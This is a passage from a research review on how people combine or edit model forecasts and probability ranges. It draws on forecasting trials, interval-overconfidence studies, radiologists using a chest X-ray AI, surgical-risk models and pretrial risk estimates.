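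Two larger trials showed model forecasts to people predicting real-world outcomes, such as exchange rates and oil prices. Both used SAGE, a platform built for a competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. For each question, forecasters divided 100% among two to five possible answers.

In the earlier trial, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, assigned unpaid volunteers at random to two groups. One saw a chart of past values. The other saw the same chart with a statistical model's forecast and a shaded 95% band around it. The researchers assumed that people in the second group mixed their own view with the model's:

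final forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × model's forecast

Nobody recorded what the forecasters thought before they saw the model, so the researchers estimated α by comparing the two groups' forecasts. It averaged 0.86, so forecasters moved only about a seventh of the way toward the model. The variance of the forecasts supports this estimate. It was 0.073 without the model and 0.052 with it, which by itself implies an α of about 0.84.

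This low weight may have been reasonable, although it looks like automation neglect. The model did worse than people on some questions, and simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that forecasters should rely mainly on their own views unless they have good reason to expect the model to do better. Forecasters gave the model somewhat more weight when it was more accurate than most people, and the more skilled half were better at this.

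People gave the model about 6 percentage points more weight when it leaned the same way they did but was more certain. By the fitted weights, a model forecast of 90% would raise a less skilled forecaster's estimate of 70% by about 2.5 points, while a model forecast of 50% would lower it by only about 1.4. Over many questions, a difference like this pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, which could have made the forecasts too extreme. In the simulations, it changed the Brier score only marginally, mostly when the model was poor. The researchers did not report calibration separately.

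The later trial came closer to testing how people edit a model's forecasts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, paid 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to forecast 398 questions over eight months. One group saw historical data, a second also saw a model's forecast where one was available, and a third could change the model as well. The third group could choose a different type of model or a different stretch of data, or set their own mean and variance for the quantity, which the software turned into probabilities. Changing the variance could make a forecast overprecise. But the 199 people in this group used the options very rarely, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of such edits.

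Seeing the model's forecasts helped the most skilled forecasters but not average ones. Combined forecasts from people who could see them had Brier scores about 6% better than those from people who could not, although this difference was not statistically significant on its own. On the 153 questions for which all the models had forecasts, the basic model scored better than a simple average of forecasts from people who had not seen it. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores, so a typical forecaster would have done better on those questions by copying the model.

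Benjamin and colleagues reported Brier scores but no coverage or calibration curves. However, their software pulled individual forecasts away from 0 and 100% before combining them, to correct for a general tendency toward overconfidence.

The evidence on language models comes from experiments that are less like editing. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants gave probabilities for possible answers to a question, then gave new ones after interacting with a language model. The average probability they put on the model's own guess rose from 53% to 81%, although the model was right only 75% of the time. This suggests overconfidence, but the comparison is rough because the 81% is a regression estimate. Participants became more accurate than they had been alone, but at 71% they were still less accurate than the model. The questions had known answers and were not forecasts. In *Introduction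 to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, an overview of recent research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues describe a retail experiment in which language models were not consistently more accurate than human experts.

### How narrow people's own ranges are

People who edit a range use their own sense of how wide it should be, and when they work alone, they make ranges far too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews studies in which people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true value. The ranges typically contained it between 30% and 60% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because nobody in these studies saw a machine's range.

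Many of the studies asked students about things they could hardly know, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. To see whether knowledge helps, McKenzie and colleagues recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the correct answer.

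When the answers were percentages, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were better centred but narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the answers were quantities, such as the number of enrolled students, experts did slightly better, with 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this was because novices struggled to give wide enough ranges for IT figures that ran into the billions.

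In a second experiment, 136 students predicted the results for the percentage questions. They expected experts' ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48% of the time. Their estimate for novices was close, but their estimate for experts was far too high. A manager who gives an experienced planner more freedom to narrow ranges may be making the same mistake.

Professionals also tend to set ranges that are too narrow in their own fields. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study of exchange-rate forecasts in which the 90% ranges of both experts and novices contained the true value only 40% to 56% of the time. They also mention a US manufacturer that planned a factory around its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. One group of auditors was an exception, giving 98% ranges for account balances that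 contained the true value 93% of the time. But the researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, so the result may be due more to the training than to their expertise.

### Why the ranges come out too narrow

Researchers have proposed several causes, and some of them apply to editing more than others.

People may set ranges too narrow because they rely on the few cases they remember. Suppose a planner remembers demand in five past Decembers and uses the lowest and highest figures as a range for the next one. If demand in all six Decembers comes from the same distribution, the new figure is equally likely to have any rank among the six. It has a two in six chance of being the lowest or highest, so the range covers only 67% of outcomes. With n remembered values, coverage is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the planner would need 19 Decembers to reach 90%. The range can be too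 narrow even if the planner remembers every figure correctly, because small samples tend to leave out extreme values. This explanation fits trivia questions and hunches better than the share-price experiment, in which students had 25 weeks of prices on the screen.

People's ranges may be too narrow because they anchor on a best guess and move too little from it in each direction. If so, asking for the best guess first should make ranges even narrower. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, gave two groups the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group gave 95% ranges directly, and these contained the truth 43% of the time. The other gave a best guess and then a plus-or-minus error, and its ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The widths did not differ significantly either. The two tasks were worded differently, so the comparison is imperfect,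 but it gives little support to anchoring on a best guess as the main cause of narrow ranges.

Anchoring could be useful when someone edits a machine's range, because people who stay close to the range they see will keep much of its width. The students in the share-price experiment changed widths by only about a fifth on average. If a model's ranges are good, hiding them until the planner has drawn a range from memory could remove this benefit.

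**Insensitivity to noise.** A noisy series needs a wider range than a calm one, but people do not adjust their ranges enough for the difference. In Lawrence and Makridakis's *Factors affecting judgmental forecasts and confidence intervals* (1989), 350 MBA students forecast 18 series with different trends and amounts of randomness. Compared with ranges from a regression, the students' ranges varied strongly with the trend but too little with the randomness.

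Suppose, for example, that a planner always draws a range of 200 units either side of the forecast. If the errors have a standard deviation of 122 units, as in the running example, coverage is 90%. It falls to 59% for a product with twice as much noise and rises to nearly 100% for one with half as much. A planner with this habit would tend to narrow the model's widest ranges, which may be wide because those products are harder to forecast.

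**A trade-off between accuracy and informativeness.** Yaniv and Foster argue that people also choose a range narrow enough to be useful to whoever receives it. An inflation forecast of 2% to 20% is very likely to be right but almost useless. In an earlier study, Yaniv and Foster asked people to compare two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. The true number was 159. Although only the wide range contained it, 90% of people preferred the narrow one.

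They measured this trade-off by dividing the error (the distance from the middle of the range to the truth) by the range's width. The truth lies inside the range if this ratio is 0.5 or less. For people who gave 95% ranges, the typical ratio was about 1.

The best evidence for the trade-off is that asking for 95% certainty made almost no difference. A third group chose ranges that they would feel comfortable giving a friend in conversation, and theirs were not significantly narrower than the 95% ranges. People seem to have given a conversational estimate whether or not the instructions attached a probability to it. To reach 95% coverage, the typical respondent in the 95% group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide, and even the best calibrated would have needed ranges five times as wide. (A few enormous misses inflate these factors.)

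People still gave wider ranges on questions where they made larger errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 in the 95% group. Part of this correlation may reflect the units, since a mountain's height in feet allows bigger errors than a count of countries. But it suggests that a planner may know which products are harder to predict without knowing how wide to make the ranges.

A 50% range should miss half the time, so a miss doesn't show that the forecast was bad. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018) found in *The boundary effect* that people still treat the edges of a range as the line between right and wrong. They told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. Geologist A gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and Geologist B a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. The forecasts are compatible, since both could come from the same distribution. The flood then reached 2, 3,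 8 or 9 km, which was outside A's range but within B's. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), people rated A 3.2 on average and B 6.1. They rated B about as highly when the flood stopped exactly at the edge of B's range as when it stopped inside.

This habit favours wide ranges after the event, so it can't by itself explain why people draw narrow ones. The pressure to be narrow comes earlier. In a similar experiment about a volcano, where the two ranges had no probabilities attached, 88% of people thought, before learning the outcome, that the geologist with the narrow range was more certain, and 87% thought that geologist used more advanced prediction models. A planner who narrows a range can therefore look competent in the meeting and be blamed for it months later, if anyone remembers the forecast. Yaniv and Foster point to the same difference in timing.

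Yaniv and Foster's United Nations result seems to conflict with Teigen and colleagues' flood experiment, since people preferred a narrow range that missed the true number even after learning that number. The examples and the questions may explain the difference. The wide range of 50 to 300 countries was nearly useless, and the narrow one missed by only nine. Yaniv and Foster also asked which estimate was better, while Teigen and colleagues asked how correct each forecast was.

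The flood experiment suggests another way edits could make ranges less calibrated. A calibrated 90% range misses one month in ten. A planner who treats each miss as the model's mistake may widen the next range after a miss and narrow it after a run of hits. These edits would respond to chance rather than to any change in the product, so they would lower coverage, as the random changes in width described in the previous section do.

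### Setting a range and judging one

In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004), people were strongly overconfident when they set their own ranges for a stated probability. The overconfidence almost disappeared when the researchers supplied the range and people only had to estimate the probability that it contained the answer.

Small samples from memory could explain the difference. Suppose the planner remembers five Decembers, with demand of 850, 940, 1,010, 1,080 and 1,150 units. The planner can estimate the chance that demand will fall between 900 and 1,100 by counting three out of five and answering 60%. A single answer is imprecise, but across many samples the average share equals the true probability. The lowest and highest values in a small sample, however, are nearly always too close together. The planner can therefore give an unbiased probability when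 the range is given, but set too narrow a range when the probability is given.

People also judge their ranges more realistically after they have set them. McKenzie and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found that when people estimate how many of their ranges contain the truth, their answer falls between the probability they were aiming for and the actual coverage. Someone who has just set twenty 90% ranges might expect 14 to contain the truth when only ten do.

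Whether an editor is setting a range or judging one depends on the software. If the planner drags the ends of a range while the label stays at "90%", they are setting it, which people do badly. This was the students' task in the share-price experiment. If the software keeps the range at 800 to 1,200 and lets the planner change "90%" to "80%", they are judging it. A planner may also do both, first judging that the model's range looks too wide and then setting new ends for it.

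Winman and colleagues produced better ranges by having people judge proposed ranges instead of setting the endpoints themselves. Each person estimates the probability that a proposed range contains the answer, and the procedure widens or narrows the range until that estimate matches the target. The method might also work with a range from a model, but their participants judged ranges that did not come with a machine's probability. A planner who sees "90%" first may accept it without thinking or lower it out of distrust.

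People can be miscalibrated even when they judge fixed ranges. The SAGE forecasters gave probabilities for fixed answers, and their individual forecasts still needed correcting for overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which finance students assigned probabilities to six fixed ranges of stock-price changes. The graduate students were more overconfident than the undergraduates. Probabilities can also be too cautious, and the research that Fildes and colleagues summarise includes a method for correcting such forecasts. So a planner who edits labels could make some probabilities too extreme and others not extreme enough.

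### Feedback that improved calibration

Yaniv and Foster note that people in early experiments kept drawing ranges that were too narrow even after researchers warned them about the problem. Feedback on actual results can work better than warnings. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions*, Bolger and Önkal-Atay (2004) asked people to draw ranges for the future values of time series with different trends and amounts of noise. The participants were overconfident at first. After feedback on their results, they drew ranges for new series and could also change the probabilities attached to those ranges, and their calibration improved significantly.

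Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to judge how noisy each series was, which the MBA students in the earlier experiment did poorly. Bolger and Önkal-Atay found that the improvement did not come from hedging, which here means drawing enormous ranges and calling them nearly certain. Since participants could change the probability as well as the range, they could also correct a range that was too narrow by lowering its probability. However, they drew their own ranges throughout, so it is still unknown whether the same feedback would improve edits to a machine's ranges.

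The students in Lim and O'Connor's sales experiment also received constant feedback, but they still made harmful edits. The two experiments differ in what people could learn from the feedback. The students' screen compared earnings with and without edits, both for the current period and in total, so they could see which edits had cost them money. But they could not tell from a loss why an edit had failed, and they could blame a single loss on bad luck. By contrast, feedback on ranges for series with different amounts of noise can show people that their ranges fail mostly on the noisy series.

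Training may help too. Benjamin and colleagues gave some of their forecasters about half an hour of instruction in probability, how the models worked and how far to trust them. The trained group then forecast more accurately than a group that had read general articles about forecasting. Benjamin and colleagues measured accuracy rather than calibration, so the gain could have come from better-informed forecasts, better-judged confidence, or both.

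Outside the laboratory, useful feedback takes time to build up. A planner who edits the range for one product sees twelve outcomes a year. If the edited 90% ranges cover only 75% of outcomes, the planner should expect three misses a year instead of about one. But the planner still has a 16% chance of seeing no more than one miss, which would make the ranges look well calibrated. Pooling the results for 20 products would give 240 outcomes a year, enough to tell 75% coverage from 90% even if the products' errors are somewhat related.

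## Experiments in which clinicians revise probabilities after seeing an AI's

Doctors often know things about a patient that a model does not, such as how long a cough has lasted, so they should have a better chance of improving a model's probabilities than students looking at computer-generated share prices. But in a large experiment with radiologists, seeing an AI's probabilities did not improve their own on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them. In two smaller trials, doctors' estimates of surgical risk improved slightly or not at all.

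The clinicians in these experiments gave their own probabilities after seeing the model's, rather than editing the model's directly. But a hospital that records the clinician's final probability in place of the model's is in effect letting the clinician override the model. The final probabilities therefore need to be compared with the model's as well as with the clinicians' first estimates.

### The radiology experiment

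Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. All the radiologists saw the X-rays, but the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI, a Stanford model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked.

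For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability on a slider with six labelled bands, from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". They also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest). Before they began, the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and had to pass a short test on how the experiment and the AI worked. Some could win a $120 bonus under a rule that rewarded honest probabilities, but the bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy.

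Ideally, researchers would compare the probabilities each radiologist gives for the same patient with and without the AI. But radiologists may remember a case, or the AI's answer to it, so Agarwal and colleagues used three experimental designs.

| Design | Radiologists | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 cases each, 15 in each of the four conditions, with no case seen twice |
| 2 | 33 | The same 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of a case |
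| 3 | 35 | 50 cases without the AI, then the same 50 with it |

Design 3 comes closest to testing how radiologists revise an estimate, but a second look at an X-ray might improve their estimates even without the AI. The gaps between sessions in Design 2 seem to have prevented carryover. Radiologists moved toward the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

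Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers counted a finding as present if a panel of five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. By this standard, the AI had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a case with the finding above one without it) of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined a radiologist's probability with the AI's in the best way reached 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities added some information to the AI's.

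### Where the AI's probabilities helped and harmed

Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' figures and the AI's by 18.3%, from about 21 percentage points to about 17. But the radiologists' figures got no closer to the panel's verdict. Their average distance from it was about 23 points without help and 0.3 points greater with the AI, a difference well within the margin of error. The clinical history reduced the distance by 4%, which was statistically significant.

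The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing it moved radiologists' estimates closer to the panel's. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its probability moved their estimates further from the panel's and led to more wrong treatment decisions. Seeing a probability between 60% and 80% also seemed to help, but there were too few such cases to be sure.

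Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the cases by the probability each radiologist had given without the AI. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This result needs more caution because ordinary inconsistency could produce a similar pattern. A radiologist who says 3% one day might say 10% on another, and people who first give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one next time, with or without an AI. Sorting by the AI's probability avoids this problem because that number stays the same.

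The AI's probabilities were closer to the panel's verdict than those of the radiologists who had seen them, even in the range below 20%, where the AI clearly helped. A hospital that replaced the AI's figures with the radiologists' would have had less accurate probabilities in these cases. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists working without it did better than the AI. The researchers use this contrast to decide which cases should go to whom, a policy covered in a later section.

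The researchers measured error as the distance between a probability and a yes-or-no verdict, which may exaggerate the AI's weakness on uncertain cases. This distance is not a proper score, because it rewards extreme answers. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain kind of shadow have the finding. A radiologist who always says 20% will be 32 points from the verdict on average, while one who always says 0% will be 20 points away. The researchers repeated the analysis using the distance from the panel's average probability, which largely avoids this problem. AI help reduced the average error by about half a point on this measure, and they report that the broad pattern of gains and losses remained.

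### How radiologists weighted the two sources

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine their own evidence with the AI's:

log-odds of final probability = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds of own estimate

The term on the left comes from the probability a radiologist gives after seeing the AI's. The radiologist's own estimate, made without the AI, already reflects how common the finding is. The weights b and d show how much the radiologist uses each source.

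The AI's evidence is the amount by which its output should change the radiologist's log-odds. If the AI is calibrated and its evidence is independent of the radiologist's, this amount is the log-odds of the AI's probability minus the log-odds of the finding's overall frequency, which is subtracted so that it isn't counted twice. If the two sources overlap, the AI's evidence is only what it adds to what the radiologist already knows, which can be much smaller and can even have the opposite sign.

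A perfect combiner would use the version that allows for overlap and set both weights to 1. The model lets the researchers define three mistakes precisely:

- Automation neglect: b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own.
- Automation bias: b is larger than d, so the AI's evidence gets too much weight.
- Signal dependence neglect, introduced earlier: the radiologist uses the version of the AI's evidence that assumes no overlap.

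Suppose a finding is present in half of all cases. A radiologist and a calibrated AI look at the same X-ray, and each estimate an 80% chance that the finding is present, or odds of 4 to 1. The table shows what the radiologist might then report.

| How the radiologist combines the two | Calculation (odds) | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| As independent, with full weight on both | 4 × 4 = 16 | 94% |
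| As independent, with half weight on the AI | 4 × √4 = 8 | 89% |
| As fully overlapping | 4 | 80% |

Halving the weight on the AI's evidence doesn't fix the mistake, because fully overlapping evidence deserves no extra weight at all.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights radiologists actually used, based on the 68 radiologists in Designs 2 and 3, who had read the same cases with and without the AI. They compared a version of the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap with two in which they allow for it. The first version fitted far better, and statistical tests rejected the other two. Its weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence and 0.88 on the radiologist's own. The radiologists therefore seem to have made two mistakes, treating the AI's evidence as independent and giving it much less weight than their own.

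With these weights, the radiologist in the example would report about 83%, close to the correct 80%. The two mistakes nearly cancel out when both sources agree and the finding is common. They do not cancel out in general. In the experiment, the panel found the two main findings in only about 15% of cases. Suppose a radiologist says 20% and the AI says 40%. The AI's 40% is well above 15%, so a radiologist who ignores the overlap will take it as evidence that the finding is present. On the log-odds scale, the AI's evidence is about 1.33 and the radiologist's own estimate is about −1.39:

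0.26 × 1.33 − 0.88 × 1.39 ≈ −0.88, or a probability of about 29%

But if the AI reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already examined and mostly dismissed, the estimate should stay at 20%.

When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than radiologists who did not. If they had combined the evidence correctly, they would have given lower ones. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so Agarwal and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's because they fear being sued for a missed diagnosis.

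They also grouped the radiologists' assessments by the expected effect of ignoring the overlap. In the table, a negative number means that seeing the AI's probability moved the assessments closer to the panel's verdict.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Actual change in error (points) | Change with perfect combination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 | −20.8 |
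| Moves it the right way, but possibly too far | 52% | +3.2 | −1.0 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 | −8.5 |

Weighted by group size, the average error barely changed, while a perfect combiner would have cut it by nearly 8 points. The groups are based on the radiologists' estimates without the AI, so the radiologists' inconsistency may explain some of the differences between groups.

Whether automation neglect looks harmful depends on whether the radiologist starts from their own estimate or the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues prove that radiologists who underweight the AI, but make no other mistake, never make worse decisions on average than they would without it. They move their own estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. A radiologist who underweights the AI while editing its estimate moves too far from it. Suppose again that a finding is present in half of all cases,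 and that a radiologist says 60% and an AI says 90% on independent evidence. The correct combination is 93%. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own evidence and a weight of 0.26 to the AI's will report about 73%, which is better than 60% but much worse than leaving the AI's 90% unchanged.

### How secure the findings are

The evidence that radiologists ignore overlap is stronger than the evidence that they underweight the AI. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' own probabilities against the panel's verdicts and re-estimated the weights, they got 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's, so the automation neglect almost disappeared. Much of the neglect may therefore reflect how radiologists use a probability slider. The model in which radiologists ignore overlap still fitted best by a wide margin. With the new weights, if the radiologist and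 the AI both say 80%, the final estimate would be about 85%.

The pattern of gains and losses also remained after recalibration. If the AI had harmed radiologists' judgments only by making them state probabilities that were too high or too low for what they knew, recalibration should have removed most of the harm. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that people combine two sources of information badly, and only partly evidence that their final probabilities are miscalibrated.

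The AI's own calibration could also account for some of the harm from uncertain predictions. In Design 1 its probabilities averaged about 31%, but the panel found airspace opacity in about 16% of cases and cardiomediastinal abnormality in about 13%. If the AI's average covers the same two findings, it overstated the risk considerably. A radiologist who accepted an inflated 40% would then give too high an estimate even without counting any evidence twice.

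The choice of panel matters too. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with the consensus of the other participants who had seen the clinical history, the AI was more accurate than only 43% of the radiologists, down from 78%. I can't easily say which standard is closer to the truth, because the specialists were more experienced but there were only five of them. AI help also looked slightly harmful on average when measured against the participants' consensus.

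CheXpert is an academic model from 2019, although Agarwal and colleagues consider it similar to the commercial products that followed. Radiologists today might trust a better model more, which would reduce automation neglect. But the overlap problem could get worse, because a radiologist would have less to add to a better model's assessment of the same image.

### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved on the two main findings when they had the AI's help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked for traits that predict who gains, using all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. He turned each probability into a yes or no at 50% and checked it against the panel. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. (These figures are high partly because most of the 15 findings are rare, so saying "no" is usually right.)

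For each radiologist, Martin compared average confidence without the AI with actual accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 88% of the time has a gap of seven points. Among equally accurate radiologists, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, roughly as large as the average gain. Doctors who know how often they are wrong may be better at judging when to defer to the AI.

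The link, though, appears only when the analysis also takes accuracy into account, and it is not statistically significant when calibration is measured in the more standard way, separately in ten probability bands. Martin also points out that these are associations, so they do not show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use an AI.

### Estimates of surgical risk before and after seeing a model's

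In two trials at the University of Florida, doctors estimated the risk of complications after surgery, saw the estimates of a model called MySurgeryRisk, and then estimated the risk again. The model predicts complications from a patient's electronic health record.

In the earlier trial, *Comparing Clinical Judgment with MySurgeryRisk Algorithm for Preoperative Risk Assessment* (Brennan, Puri and colleagues, 2018), 20 intensive care doctors each read summaries of eight to ten past cases from a set of 150. They rated the risk of six complications in each case from 0 to 100, then rated the risks again after seeing the model's scores and the main factors behind them.

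The doctors' AUROCs improved by 2% to 5% for every complication except death within 30 days, although only the increase for cardiovascular complications was statistically significant. The doctors also improved significantly for kidney injury and long stays in intensive care on a measure that subtracts patients moved to the wrong risk category from those moved to the right one.

The doctors probably still did worse than the model after revising their estimates. Their first estimates had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The model was significantly better for every complication except cardiovascular ones, with AUROCs of up to 0.85. Even if the doctors' best AUROC rose by 0.05, it would reach only 0.74. The doctors also had no information that the model lacked, because their summaries came from the same records. On this evidence, a hospital would have done better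 to use the model's estimates than the doctors' revised ones.

Some of the trial's evidence of improvement is weaker than it looks. Brennan and colleagues report that doctors mostly moved their estimates in the right direction, but they tested this only on patients who had a complication and whose risk the doctor had put below the model's estimate, and on patients who had no complication and whose risk the doctor had put above it. In all these cases, moving toward the model's estimate was bound to be an improvement. The test left out the cases in which moving toward it would have made the doctor's estimate worse. The trial also had no group that made second estimates without seeing the model's, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the case.

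The trial also provides little evidence about calibration. The researchers chose cases so that each complication would be common enough to study, and 16% of the patients died within 30 days, compared with 1.9% in a later group of surgical patients at the same hospital. A model that was perfectly calibrated for ordinary patients would seem to badly underestimate the risk of death in this sample, and a doctor who raised its estimates would seem to be correcting it.

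The later trial, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Ren, Loftus and colleagues, 2022), used current patients. It put an updated version of the model on surgeons' phones and collected their estimates for 100 cases before and after they saw the model's predictions. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Complication | Surgeons before | Surgeons after | Model |
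|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the veins | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Long time on a ventilator | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Neurological complications | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Wound complications | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Long stay in intensive care | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Cardiovascular complications | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kidney injury | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The surgeons' AUROC scores barely changed after they saw the model's estimates. They probably rarely revised their own estimates, although revisions that keep patients in the same order don't affect AUROC. Ignoring the model hurt their scores most on blood clots, where it did far better than they did. They seem to have been right to keep their own estimates on kidney injury, where the model did worse than they did.

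With so few cases, most of these differences could be due to chance. Only the model's advantage on blood clots was significant both before and after surgeons saw its predictions. If the 100 cases were typical of the hospital's patients, only five or six had a clot. The surgeons would also have needed to know in advance where the model was strong, which they could hardly have learned from 100 cases.

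The two trials suggest that how much doctors should defer to a model depends partly on whether they have information it lacks. The intensive care doctors knew only what was in the summaries, and their first estimates were often little better than chance. The surgeons, who may well have met their patients and knew what operation they planned, matched the model or came close on several complications. A later section covers surgeons who adjust a risk calculator's scores in routine use.

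### Using a supplied probability in decisions

Clinicians sometimes accept a model's probability more readily when they only have to act on it. In a study of telephone consultations for flu, Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022) gave 202 primary care clinicians descriptions of patients and asked how likely each was to have flu (*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*). They compared the answers with a risk score based on symptoms. By this standard, the clinician's estimate was too high in 56% of cases, too low in 21%, and within a quarter of the score's value in 23%.

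The clinicians then saw the score's probability, the result of a home flu test and a new probability that combined the two. They changed their decision in 52% of cases, and the share of patients they asked to come in for an examination fell from 41% to 20%.

Cai and colleagues did not ask clinicians for a revised probability, but the clinicians' treatment decisions are indirect evidence of how they used the supplied one. Before seeing it, they tended to start treatment when their own estimate was above about 63%. Afterwards, they tended to do so when the supplied probability was above about 59%. If they had privately adjusted the supplied figures substantially, up or down, this threshold should have shifted more. They seem to have taken the figures more or less at face value, perhaps because they had little other information or because the researchers presented the score as the patient's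 actual likelihood of flu.

Clinicians' trust in an AI can also change over time, which experiments lasting a few sessions cannot show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists, across more than 100,000 scans, through the introduction of an AI that flags pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Individual rejection rates ranged from almost none to about half.

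The AI in that hospital system gave a yes or no, so radiologists had no probability to edit. The falling rejection rate could mean that they learned how reliable the AI was and overcame an early automation neglect, or that they stopped checking its answers, which would be automation bias. Follow-up scans are only a partial check on the radiologists' decisions. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no embolism according to both the radiologist and the AI. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved some of the clots.

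## Experiments on how AI users reinterpret a stated confidence

When people outside medicine see an algorithm's probability before giving their own, their answers usually improve, but most people still do worse than the algorithm. One reason is that users rarely accept a stated 80% as given. They mentally adjust it according to how much they trust the algorithm. The algorithm's stated confidence can also change how sure they feel about their own answers.

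### Lay people with an algorithm's risk estimates

When US judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, many see a statistical estimate of the risk that a released defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a similar risk model and tested how 554 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used it. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and gave the probability, in steps of 10%, that each defendant would violate the terms of release. A bonus rewarded honest probabilities, and some participants also saw the model's estimate.

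People who saw only the profiles had an average Brier score of 0.244. Those who also saw the model's estimate scored 0.214, and the model alone scored 0.193. (Green and Chen reported one minus these figures.) Seeing the estimate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between people and the model. Participants matched the model 41% of the time, went higher 27% of the time and lower 32%. If the model was calibrated and these departures added no information, departures of about 19 percentage points each would explain why participants who saw the estimate scored 0.021 worse than the model.

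Of the 156 people who described their strategy, about half started from the model's estimate and adjusted it, while 37% first formed their own view and then took the model into account. The two groups scored about the same. The ten people who completely followed the model did best.

Participants tended to go above the model's estimate for defendants who were young, faced a violent charge, had more arrests and convictions, or had missed a court date before. The model had already used these facts, so participants were counting them twice, much as the radiologists did with evidence from the X-ray. Participants went above the model's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants. Once Green and Chen accounted for the other facts, race had no significant link with departures from the model's estimate, but Black defendants had more prior arrests and convictions on average, so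 the double counting affected them more.

Later that year, Green and Chen reported a larger experiment in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In it, 1,156 people judged pretrial release cases and 732 judged whether borrowers would repay a loan, with 40 cases per person. The table shows Brier scores for some of the groups. The last row gives the score for predicting the overall rate in every case, which was 32% for violations of release and 26% for unpaid loans.

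| | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| People who gave an estimate, saw the model's and then revised | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| People who saw the model's estimate and learned each outcome afterwards | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| Model alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |
| Overall frequency for every case | 0.219 | 0.192 |

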